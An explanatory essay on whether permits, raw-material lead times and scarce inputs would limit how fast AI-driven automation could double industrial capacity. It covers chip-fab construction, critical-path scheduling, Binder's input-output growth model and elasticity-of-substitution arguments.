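# Permits, raw materials and transport as limits on how fast new factories can be built

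## How a factory gets built and what sets its finish date

Industrial capacity is the amount that an economy's factories, mines and power plants can produce in a year. It grows when firms get more out of existing plants or build new ones. A large factory commonly takes several years to go from the decision to build it to full output. Part of that time is construction, and much of the rest is spent waiting for approvals, raw materials, made-to-order machines, and the ships and trucks that carry these goods. Each of these has a lead time, which is the time between ordering or applying for something and having it ready for use.

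Forecasters of advanced AI disagree about how much factory lead times would limit industrial growth. If AI systems and robots made labour cheap and abundant, firms could staff as many building sites as they liked, including sites for factories that make more robots. Some forecasters expect industrial capacity would then double every year or two, even after accounting for delays. Others expect the slowest input to limit growth, however cheap labour becomes. Both views depend on what delays a factory, so this section follows one from bare land to full output.

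### The stages of a project

Semiconductor plants, or fabs, are among the most demanding factories to build. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported figures for a very large fab from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build nearly 300 fabs. Such a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 15,000 to 20,000 worker-years at 2,000 hours a year. Crews place 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, pour 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and run 5,600 miles of cable. The cleanroom, where filtered air keeps particles off the chips, can cover 430,000 square feet and hold 2,000 process tools. The fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 to $6 billion for the building and its systems.

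Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* reports that a single factory uses 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 75,000 tons of steel. These are Exyte's numbers in metric units, so the two sources probably count as one estimate. Intel's fact sheet *What does it take to build a fab?* (2023) describes a smaller plant with 1,200 tools, which takes 7,000 construction workers three to four years to build and costs more than $10 billion.

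The owner starts with a site and a design. At a panel hosted by the materials supplier Entegris, Blaschitz put early planning at under 1 percent of the total cost and urged owners to begin it long before construction, because it establishes how much power, water and gas the site will need and makes approvals go more smoothly (Entegris, *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence*). Designers tend to work backwards from the machines. *Closing the Loop*, by the US contractor JE Dunn, divides the job into the base building, the pipework that branches out to the machines, and the installation of the machines, and has planners start from the installation. This is harder because chipmakers are often still changing the machines while the architects design the building around them.

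Permits come next, or ideally at the same time as the previous step. A fab may need approval to build, to emit air pollutants and to discharge waste water, and some approvals must be granted before construction starts. During the same months, the owner orders the items that take longest to arrive. *Key Lessons Learned from High-Precision Fab Delivery* (2026), by another contractor, Austin Commercial, lists cleanroom systems, gas and chemical infrastructure, electrical equipment and specialty tools among the items to buy early.

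Construction then begins. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, Paul Fullam of the engineering firm Jacobs says it goes from bottom to top and from outside to inside, starting with the piles and foundations, followed by the concrete and steel shell, the interiors, and finally the pipes, ducts and wiring. Design continues during construction. Contractors also build whole sections off site and ship them in. Fullam said this off-site work usually makes up 20 to 30 percent of labour hours, and that clients now want half or more.

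Most of the structure serves one floor, the cleanroom. In Intel's layout, a deck of fans sits above the cleanroom, and two levels below it hold pumps, transformers, chillers and large pipes. All of this needs electricity and water from off site, and a utility may have to extend or reinforce the supply.

Commissioning, the testing that shows a plant works as designed, begins before the production tools start running. According to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*, engineers first run the building's systems under load, measure the air and check the controls, then connect the tools. Each tool has dozens of connections, so a large fab has well over 100,000 points where power, gas, chemicals, water, exhaust or data go in or out. The operator then tunes the process and raises output to its planned level, a stage called ramp-up.

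A new factory also needs time to ramp up production after it is built. C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (TSMC, 2026). He said more than once that there were "no shortcuts." The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026. The company had planned to install tools that year and begin volume production in the second half of 2027, a date it had already brought forward but which was still at least 18 months away.

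### The critical path

Many stages of a project run at the same time, so adding up their durations overstates how long the whole project takes. The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, sets the finish date, and only shortening this chain brings that date forward.

James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, worked out the method in the late 1950s. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, drew each job as an arrow between two events, so that a job can start only when every arrow leading into its first event is complete. They counted deliveries as jobs too. The earliest possible time of an event j is then

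t(j) = max [ t(i) + y(i, j) ],

where y(i, j) is the duration of the job that runs from event i to event j, and the maximum covers all the jobs that lead into j. In words, an event happens when the last of the things it depends on has happened. Working through the diagram from start to end gives the earliest finish date. Working back from that date gives the latest time at which each job can end without delaying the project. The slack between the two is the job's float. Jobs on the critical path have none.

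In this example, which uses invented numbers, a factory project has two chains of work, and the plant can open when both are complete.

- Path A: design 6 months, permit 12, construction 16, tool installation 6. Total 40 months.
- Path B: design 6 months, delivery of a large transformer 32, connection to the grid 3. Total 41 months.

The plant opens in month 41. If robots cut the construction time from 16 months to 8, path A shrinks to 32 months. The plant still opens in month 41, because the owner has to wait nine months for electricity after the building is finished and its tools are in place.

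| Change | Path A | Path B | Plant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 41 | Month 41 |
| Halve construction to 8 months | 32 | 41 | Month 41 |
| Get the transformer 8 months sooner | 40 | 33 | Month 40 |
| Halve construction and get the transformer 8 months sooner | 32 | 33 | Month 33 |
| Cut design from 6 months to 4 | 38 | 39 | Month 39 |
| Order the transformer on day one, before the design is ready | 40 | 35 | Month 40 |
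| Receive the permit 3 months late | 43 | 41 | Month 43 |

Getting the transformer eight months sooner saves only one month, because Path A is then the longer chain. Also halving construction time raises the saving to eight months, far more than the two changes save separately. Each month cut from design saves a month overall, because both chains start with design. A permit that arrives three months late delays the project by two months, even though the permit was not originally on the critical path. This is why *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide advises managers to watch near-critical paths as well.

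Real projects have hundreds of chains, but few of the jobs in them affect the finish date. Kelley and Walker first tried the method on a live project with a $10 million chemical plant. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) identifies it as a DuPont hydrogen and ammonia facility in New Jersey. About 10 percent of its 393 construction jobs were critical. Of 156 design and delivery items, seven were critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had missed three of them. The computer produced a schedule two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, and could cut a further two months for a 1 percent rise in direct costs. These savings remained theoretical because DuPont did not run the site by the test team's schedule. Walker recalled that managers of the time responded to delays by "beating the project to death" with manpower, adding workers to every job at once. Most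 of the money spent on those extra workers went to jobs that already had time to spare.

Kelley and Walker gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take no matter how much is spent on it. They also found that as planners shorten a project, more of its jobs become critical. Saving the first few months costs little because only one or two jobs have to be shortened. Cutting a four-year project to one year means shortening nearly every job, and the finish date then depends on whichever chain of jobs first reaches its minimum duration.

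### Long waits and capped queues

A long lead time does not by itself limit how many factories a country can build. If the wait is known, firms can apply for permits or place orders early, do other work while they wait, and have many projects waiting at once. Each fab takes years, but TSMC does not have to finish one before starting the next. In January 2026, it had one Arizona fab in production, a second waiting for tools, a third under construction, and a permit application under way for a fourth (TSMC 2026).

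If every plant takes L years to build, the number that open in year t equals the number that firms started in year t − L. If starts double every year, openings also double every year, L years later. The wait delays openings without changing their growth rate, provided that firms can start new plants without needing the output of those still under construction.

A throughput limit is a cap on how many units a supplier, or how many approvals an office, can complete in a year. Ordering earlier does not raise it. Suppose a permit office clears 20 applications a year, and firms file 40 in the first year, 80 in the second and 160 in the third. The backlog is 20 after one year, 80 after two and 220 after three. A firm that then joins the back of the queue will wait 11 years, and applying sooner would only have pushed another firm back. By contrast, an office that spends three years on each application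 but can handle any number at once would issue 40, 80 and 160 permits for the same filings, each batch three years after it was filed.

A delay and a cap can look alike from the outside, because a cap also causes a long wait once enough people are in the queue. The difference shows when demand rises. If the wait stays at three years while applications quadruple, it is a plain delay, but if it stretches from one year to 11, there is a cap.

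To overlap these waits, a company has to know years ahead what to order, and has to pay for it. Stephen Rothrock of ATREG, a firm that brokers sales of fabs, told the Entegris panel that owners whose public funding arrives early enough can reserve scarce tools 18 to 24 months ahead. Wei said in January that the big cloud companies had told him they began work on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now their bottleneck. This account is second-hand and comes from customers who wanted him to build more fabs, though it fits the way such firms plan. He also admitted to being "very nervous" about TSMC's spending of $52 to $56 billion for the year, which would be a disaster if the demand failed to appear.

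By July TSMC had raised that budget to between $60 and $64 billion, and its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with tool suppliers well in advance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). His statement is good evidence that a large buyer can plan around a known wait. It is weaker evidence about caps, because TSMC presumably made its plans with the suppliers' capacity in mind, and reserving a machine for one chipmaker may leave another without one.

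### Cheaper production and faster expansion

People expect cheap labour to lower the cost of making each unit and to shorten the time it takes to add capacity, and it is easy to confuse the two. A firm that puts cheaper workers, human or robotic, into a plant it already owns lowers its costs straight away, but this does not give it a second plant.

Asked in January 2026 whether that year's capital spending would ease the chip shortage, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, with the new supply coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then, the company would rely on getting more wafers out of its existing fabs.

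Cheap labour reduces the cost of a factory more reliably than it reduces the time needed to build it. The total cost is the sum of all the items, so making any item cheaper lowers it, even if only slightly. When jobs run in parallel, the finish date depends on the longest path, so speeding up a job on any other path doesn't bring it forward.

Cheap labour at the building site can directly reduce only a limited part of a fab's cost. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts equipment at over 80 percent of a fab's capital cost. Estimates for a smaller fab by the consultancy Deloitte, reported by Semiconductor Engineering, leave closer to 60 percent after the cost of the building. On either figure, most of the money goes to companies that make machines elsewhere. Cheap labour would lower their costs too, but only as it spread through their own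 and their suppliers' factories.

Shortages of skilled workers delay projects, but the delay can be small relative to the shortage. Blaschitz told the Entegris panel that a single large fab can need 500 to 800 welders at its peak, which many regions cannot supply, and that this directly lengthens schedules. Robots that could weld would help there. In one case that Kelley and Walker describe, a schedule called for 27 mechanics when only eight were available. Rearranging the work to suit eight made the critical path only about 20 percent longer.

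Adding workers stops speeding up construction once the site has no room for them. Kelley and Walker give the example of a job that could use ten men in a space that holds five, and at the New Jersey plant the regular schedulers had planned to bring in workers faster than the site could take them. Robots might raise that limit by being smaller than welders or by working through the night. Whether they would also get the transformer delivered sooner depends on what its manufacturer is short of. Cheap robots may shorten the wait if it lacks skilled winders, but if it lacks electrical steel or factory space, they will help only after someone has expanded the supply of those, which has its own lead times.

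## The view that industry could double every year or two despite delays

A transformer maker that runs short of electrical steel needs more steel mills, and the mills need machines, buildings and transformers of their own. Forecasters who expect very fast growth despite these dependencies estimate a doubling time of about a year or two. This is how long the whole system of mines, factories and power plants would take to build a second copy of itself, including delays, if robots and AI did all the work.

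### Why full automation would change the growth rate

Extra factories are of little use today without workers to staff them. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), bases his case for rapid industrial growth on this point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could produce workers as well as machines, their owners would benefit from reinvesting far more, and each round of new factories would help to build the next.

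Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already described this mechanism using growth theory in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. An economy's capital stock, meaning its machines, buildings and other equipment, grows when people invest more. Spending doesn't expand the workforce in the same way, so capital grows faster than the number of people available to use it. As Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises the argument, AI that replaces workers would let people increase every key input by spending more. The capital stock could then keep growing without running into a shortage of labour. Erdil and Besiroglu thought very fast growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted, and they listed regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

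*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct it, self-replicating robots could double in something like a year, rather than a month or a decade. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar reach that figure in two ways, which they describe as a preliminary sketch. One compares the value of a factory's physical capital with the value the factory adds each year. If the two are about equal, the factory earns the price of a second factory in about a year. The other compares the cost of making a humanoid robot with the yearly wage of a productive manual worker, which gives the time the robot takes to pay for itself. (Their table prints both fractions upside down, which does no harm when the answer is close to one.)

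Both estimates concern a single factory or robot whose owner can buy everything else needed. The owner of a factory that earns back its price in a year can buy a second one only if other firms have made the steel, cement and machine tools. If all owners try to double their factories at once, those firms have to double too. Binder's model is meant to account for this.

### How Binder calculates the maximum growth rate

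Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays, starts from input-output tables, which are national accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 2017.

Everything an industry produces in a year has to go somewhere. Binder counts five uses: inputs that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, new capital, household consumption and exports. He sets exports to zero. The remaining four give what he calls the material balance:

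x = A x + D x + B (dx/dt) + c

Here x is a list of the yearly output of every industry, and c is what households consume. The three capital letters are tables of coefficients:

- A records how much of each product an industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars.
- B records how much of each capital good an industry must own per dollar of yearly output. Capital goods are things used to produce other things, such as lathes, factory buildings and power plants.
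- D records how much of each capital good wears out per dollar of output and needs replacing. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 percent.

The term B (dx/dt) accounts for growth. To raise its yearly output by a dollar, an industry must first acquire the capital to produce that extra dollar, so faster growth takes a larger share of current output.

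To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate g. The balance then becomes

x = (A + D + gB) x.

At a low growth rate g, the economy produces more than it needs for inputs, replacements and expansion. As g rises, expansion takes more, until at the maximum growth rate the economy reinvests all its output and nothing is left over. Economists also call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who first worked out how to compute it. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of non-negative numbers, guarantees that only one mix of industries can sustain this rate.

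A made-up economy with two industries shows the arithmetic. Steel mills make steel, and machine shops turn the steel into machines for both industries. Robots do the work and cost nothing.

- Each machine takes 3 tonnes of steel.
- A mill needs 0.25 machines for each tonne it makes a year.
- A shop needs 0.5 machines for each machine it makes a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

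Suppose the shops make 100 machines a year. They use 300 tonnes of steel, so the mills must own 75 machines. The shops must own 50, which brings the economy's total to 125. Wear destroys 12.5 of them a year, which leaves 87.5 of the 100 new ones to add to the stock. Dividing 87.5 by 125 gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year.

Growth compounds continuously in this kind of model, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate. At 0.70 a year, the toy economy doubles in almost exactly one year. If people take 40 of the 100 machines for their own use, only 47.5 go towards expansion, growth falls to 0.38 a year, and doubling takes 22 months.

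Now suppose each machine takes a year to reach its user and start work. The machines starting work today left the shops a year ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate consistent with this delay is about 0.42 a year, which means that a year ago the shops made only about 65 machines for every 100 they make now. Of those 65, 12.5 replace worn-out machines, and the other 53 or so enlarge a stock of 125 by 42 percent. The one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 20, but growth continues.

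### Results for the US economy

Binder runs the same calculation with 398 industries. He adds public roads, water systems and power utilities to the private capital stock because factories depend on this infrastructure even when their owners do not pay for it directly. This raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Then he adds two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost continuously. A server with eight AI chips, plus its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 workers. Each existing industry buys robots and computing in proportion to its current wage bill.

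The results depend heavily on how many hours a week the plants run. Binder takes one set of figures from actual operations and another from a survey in which the Census Bureau asks manufacturers what they could produce in an emergency, with staff working around the clock and realistic stops for maintenance. The table shows annual growth rates as he adds each complication to the ones before it.

| What the calculation includes | Today's hours | Doubling time | Round the clock | Doubling time |
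|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

A rate of 0.79 a year multiplies output by 2.2 in twelve months. Binder also gives a theoretical ceiling of 1.26, including the cost of robots, for plants that never stop, and expects a robot economy to fall between that and the round-the-clock figures. The third row doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to represent poorer ores and more expensive energy. The first three steps and the lags together lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.85 to 0.59, a smaller drop than the last step causes.

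For that last step, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save. The chosen growth rate is (g − ρ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 closely reproduces his figures and implies that people would reinvest a little over half of what they produce. Binder thinks the share could be higher because countries and firms compete. If two countries start out equal and can both grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce about twice as much within two years as one that reinvests half.

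Consumption therefore slows growth more than anything else in the table, and the headline's "year or two" depends on it. If factories run today's hours and households consume their share, the economy doubles every three years. The August article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is about twice the doubling time before mining costs and lags are counted, so the 20-month figure apparently excludes them.

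Two of the cost assumptions also matter more than the article suggests. It says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect on growth. In the series, making the robots ten times more expensive and the computing needs ten times larger cuts the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. Replacing fossil fuels entirely with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at 2030 prices, gives a similar rate of 0.45 before allowing for lags or consumption.

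Neither change brings growth anywhere near the few percent a year of modern economies. Binder's larger point is that "no combination of resource constraints or construction lags can close the gap." He also repeated the free-labour calculation, at today's hours, for 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

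Binder has revised these figures once, on 9 May 2026, when he recalibrated the robot and computing industries to make them more realistic. This lowered the growth rates moderately. The figures given here are the revised ones.

### What construction lags do to the rate

Binder measures delay by the construction lag, the average time that money and materials are tied up in a project before it produces anything. This is shorter than the construction time because money and materials go in throughout construction. In a factory that takes 12 months to build, the concrete in the foundations is tied up for 12 months and the last cables for almost no time. If the work is spread evenly, the average is six months, so Binder takes the lag to be about half the construction time.

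Binder then treats delay as extra capital that structures require. Suppose the economy grows at rate g and a structure has a lag of L years. Its materials could instead have gone into something that started producing at once, which would have grown by a factor of e^(gL) by the time the structure opened, where e is about 2.718. He multiplies the capital requirement for structures by this factor and recalculates the growth rate. The new rate is lower, which makes the factor smaller, so he repeats the calculation until the rate and the factor are consistent.

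This table shows his results with plants running round the clock and the cost of robots included, but before mining costs and consumption.

| Lag for structures | Growth, no equipment lag | Doubling time | Growth, six-month equipment lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.64 | 13 months |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 11 months | 0.61 | 14 months |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 0.58 | 14 months |
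| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.46 | 18 months |

With no equipment lag, a two-year lag for structures, which means about four years of building, cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. This lengthens the doubling time by only six and a half months. The effect is mild for two reasons. Structures make up roughly half of the capital in the fast-growing economy, so the delay doesn't affect the other half. Slower growth also reduces how much a delay raises the effective cost of a structure. A two-year wait would multiply that cost by 4.9 at a growth rate of 0.79, but by 2.7 at 0.49.

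Binder's headline rate of 0.59 assumes a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction, within the one to two years he says most factories take. He thinks robot crews could cut the building time to three to six months, close to the 168 days Tesla took to build its car plant in Shanghai, so his headline rate is more cautious than his own forecast.

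His method also applies to much slower projects. By his rule, a chip plant that takes two and a half years to build has an average lag of 15 months, and a steady 18-month rise in output after that adds about nine more. The total is two years, which matches the bottom row. Even if every structure took as long as one of TSMC's fabs, the economy would still double in about a year and a half if people consumed nothing.

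In the third part of the series, Binder gives a simpler formula that shows when lags would begin to dominate. Imagine an economy with one product, which grows at rate a when nothing has to wait. If all new capital takes L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a e^(−gL).

The growth rate g stays close to a when L is short compared with the doubling time, but when L is long, the lag largely determines g, and even large improvements in the productivity of capital add little. With a = 0.79, an average lag of two years on all capital, equipment included, gives a doubling time of 22 months. A lag of five years gives 2.9 years, and ten years gives 4.3. The doubling time passes two years only if the average lag across the whole economy exceeds about 2.4 years, which means nearly five years of building for everything from power plants to forklifts.

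That margin is wide only while the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvests half, a starts at about 0.40, and a lag of less than five months is enough to push the doubling time past two years. Even with long delays, growth is still many times faster than today's, but ordinary delays combined with ordinary consumption are enough to raise the doubling time from one or two years to three.

### The first doubling takes longer

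All of these rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no economy now has. Construction makes up 4.7 percent of US output today but 19.5 percent in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent to 17.1 percent.

In the toy economy, growth depends on the mix of machines. Suppose it has the same 125 machines, but 100 are in steel mills and only 25 in machine shops. The shops can then make only 50 machines a year, and the mills are mostly idle. After wear, the stock grows by 30 percent a year instead of 70. The best plan is to send every new machine to the shops until the balance is right.

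Binder models this rebalancing for the United States with a coarser set of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment where to invest. No industry can produce more than its installed capacity allows, and household consumption cannot fall below its present level. Over a long enough period, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired products near the end, so the plan hardly depends on what those products are.

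He uses energy as the measure of progress because everything needs it and because it grows most slowly. Power generation is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare output to redirect towards it, and new plants take a lot of capital. Output of machinery and metals can double within months, but energy output takes 2.4 years, even with round-the-clock operation, full reinvestment and no lags.

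With realistic lags and saving, Binder estimates that the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. In one of his cases, people save half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, so energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If they save only 30 percent and new capital takes a full year, the first doubling takes just under seven years. In Binder's article, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

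So even in the optimistic account, the early years look more like a very large investment boom than an explosion. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first. His planner avoids this confusion because it knows from the first day which industries will run short. It also begins with mature automation. Binder notes that early projects may be slower while builders learn to use robots, and that the economy may have shifted partly towards capital goods before full automation arrives.

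### Later parts of the series

The third and fourth parts raise the estimates. In the third, Binder lets producers change their methods to suit cheap robot labour. Firms no longer need offices or driver's cabs, they choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and they run every plant closer to the standard of the best. He also allows production methods from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output. His central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months before allowing for consumption.

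He is most confident about removing offices and other human facilities. He acknowledges that the limits on how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become are engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

The third part also replaces the two lags with a separate one for each industry, including time to start up chip plants, refineries and other complex processes. This changes the original result only slightly, from 0.63 a year with the simpler method to 0.68. For his forecast of an automated economy, however, Binder removes regulatory time and cuts physical times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated. He also counts only the time it takes to make a machine, not the time customers wait in a queue. For example, he allows three months for a large power transformer, though buyers wait years for one.

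He makes that choice because he is asking about steady growth. Transformer makers would then have expanded in step with everyone else, so there would be no backlog. His answer is much less informative about the first few years, when the backlogs exist and the makers have yet to expand.

In the fourth part, Binder considers how quickly an energy system could produce as much energy as went into building it. He designs a stripped-down solar grid, meant to last one year, and finds that the grid and the factories that make its parts could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on decades of engineering advances, including a type of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale. He concludes that energy need not limit growth to present rates, but acknowledges that vehicles, robots and chips might, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

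### Which omissions could change the result

Binder's model is strongest where it deals with delay. Its gaps matter most if it omits a limit on how fast a necessary input can expand, because steady growth at 0.59 a year requires every such input to grow at that rate.

He treats the United States as a closed economy, with no exports and every input made at home by US methods. This is true of the world as a whole. For a single country, the assumption mostly affects the timing. A country that can import machine tools and transformers would get through the early years faster than the model implies, and one that loses access to them would first have to build the industries it lacks. The long-run rate would change only if the country could not make an essential input, buy it, or do without it. Binder's comparison between countries suggests that the general structure of industry is similar across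 rich economies, but it cannot show that each of them could manage without trade, since the countries' tables all describe economies that trade.

The model also has no term for permits, although Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, presents an interview with Binder as covering annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation." Lengthening the model's lag to include an approval period would overstate the harm, because few materials sit idle while an owner waits for permission to build. If the wait were predictable and approvals were not capped, permits would mostly delay the first wave of plants.

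Firms would still need unusual foresight. At 0.59 a year, an economy grows almost sixfold in three years, so with a three-year wait firms would have to apply now for nearly six times as many plants as they are starting. A limit on how many plants permit offices can approve would lower the growth rate itself. If approvals can rise by only 10 percent a year, so can the number of new plants. Firms could respond by building larger plants or getting more from existing ones. Binder himself expects that some country would always allow the build-out.

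The most serious weakness may be that the categories are so broad. Even 398 industries combine thousands of products, and Binder has capital data for only about 70 broader groups, so each detailed industry is assigned its group's figure. A dollar spent on a conveyor belt counts the same as a dollar spent on a part that only one firm can make.

Binder's estimated growth rate falls when he uses fewer, broader industries, from 0.61 in the detailed version to 0.57 with 71 industries and 0.54 with 45, so grouping does not automatically make the estimate too high. But these comparisons test only the effect of averaging together industries that need different amounts of capital. They don't test whether a particular component can expand as fast as the group it belongs to.

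A reader commented on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that advanced chip production could hold back the rest of industry, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for the longer lead times. He conceded that he had not looked into it in detail, and that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector."

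His reply answers the objection about delay, because chipmakers can overlap their projects. It does not show how fast the plants' suppliers can grow, and even an input that makes up a small share of total cost can limit output if nothing can replace it. Suppose one precision part accounts for a hundredth of the value of machinery. If more money and robots let its makers expand at 0.59 a year, the shortage passes and only the first doubling is late. If they can add no more than a fifth to their capacity each year, and designers find no substitute, machine output will also grow by a fifth a year and take almost four years to double.

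## The view that the slowest input sets the pace

A weak link is an input that limits output because nothing else can do its job, such as a precision part whose makers can add only a fifth to their capacity each year. Economists also speak of the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People who expect AI to raise growth only modestly often rely on some version of this idea. Their argument holds however quickly steel mills and machine shops could copy themselves, as long as one necessary input cannot keep up.

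### How one scarce input holds back the rest

A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = [(1 − s)K^r + sR^r]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e.

K stands for everything that money and robots can multiply, such as machines, buildings and robot labour. R is an input that they cannot multiply, and Y is output. All three start at 1, and s is R's initial share of spending. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If R becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to K, and firms respond by using about 5 percent less R relative to K, e is 0.5.

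Suppose s is 0.1, R stays fixed and K grows without limit. When e is below one, r is negative, so K^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches s^(1/r) × R. If e is 0.5, r is −1 and output can never exceed 10 times its starting level. If e is 0.2, r is −4 and the limit is about 1.8 times the starting level.

| K grows to | Output if e = 0.2 | Output if e = 0.5 | Output if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times its start | 1.59 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
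| 10 times | 1.78 | 5.26 | 7.94 |
| 100 times | 1.78 | 9.17 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 1.78 | 10 | No limit |

At the lowest elasticity, doubling K takes output most of the way to its ceiling, and all further increases together add only another 12 percent. When e is exactly one, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, output has no ceiling. Some forecasts of explosive growth depend on that assumption. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough to set off explosive growth. The article notes that its Cobb-Douglas formula rules out bottlenecks, and that with bottlenecks the extra growth would trail off.

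A scarce input usually grows a little. Suppose R grows at 0.03 a year and K at 0.6, close to Binder's headline rate for an automated economy. Output then grows at an average of the two rates, weighted by each input's current share of spending. With e at 0.5, output growth starts at 0.54 a year, then falls to 0.23 after five years and below 0.05 after ten. With e at 0.2, it falls below 0.08 within two years. In the long run output is a fixed multiple of R, so it also grows at 0.03. The example overstates K's growth, because K consists of goods that the economy has to make and could not keep growing at 0.6 once output slowed.

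R becomes more expensive as it becomes scarce. With e at 0.5 and R fixed, a tenfold increase in K raises R's share of spending from 10 percent to 53 percent and its price relative to output 28-fold. Anyone who could make more R, or design a product that needed less of it, would become very rich. The formula leaves out this incentive because it takes the supply of R as given. An input belongs in K if enough money and robots can produce more of it.

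### How low the elasticity is

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up production. They start from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The average in one survey of those studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the studies' estimates, which partly reflect firms moving whole tasks from people to machines.

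Their other evidence comes from spending on computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

Neither kind of evidence is closely about copper, transformers or permits. Over a few months the elasticity for these inputs may be close to zero, since a plant designed around a particular transformer can't open without it. Over several years engineers can redesign the plant, and the elasticity rises. A single value of e hides this difference, which matters a good deal in a dispute about how fast factories can be built.

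With their value of e, Jones and Tonetti find that large advances in AI have small effects on output. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 2 percent if e were 0.5, and by less if e were 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. If all of it could be done at no cost, output would rise by 18 percent with e at 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level at 0.75.

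Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar result from a journal article by Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs adds 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when e is 0.2. The blog adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so scarcity will still limit the production of energy and physical goods.

### When the last weak links go

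Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation produces new ideas, which in turn speed up automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would exceed 6 percent a year by 2030. If, in addition, machines eventually did everything, income in the model would become infinite around 2060.

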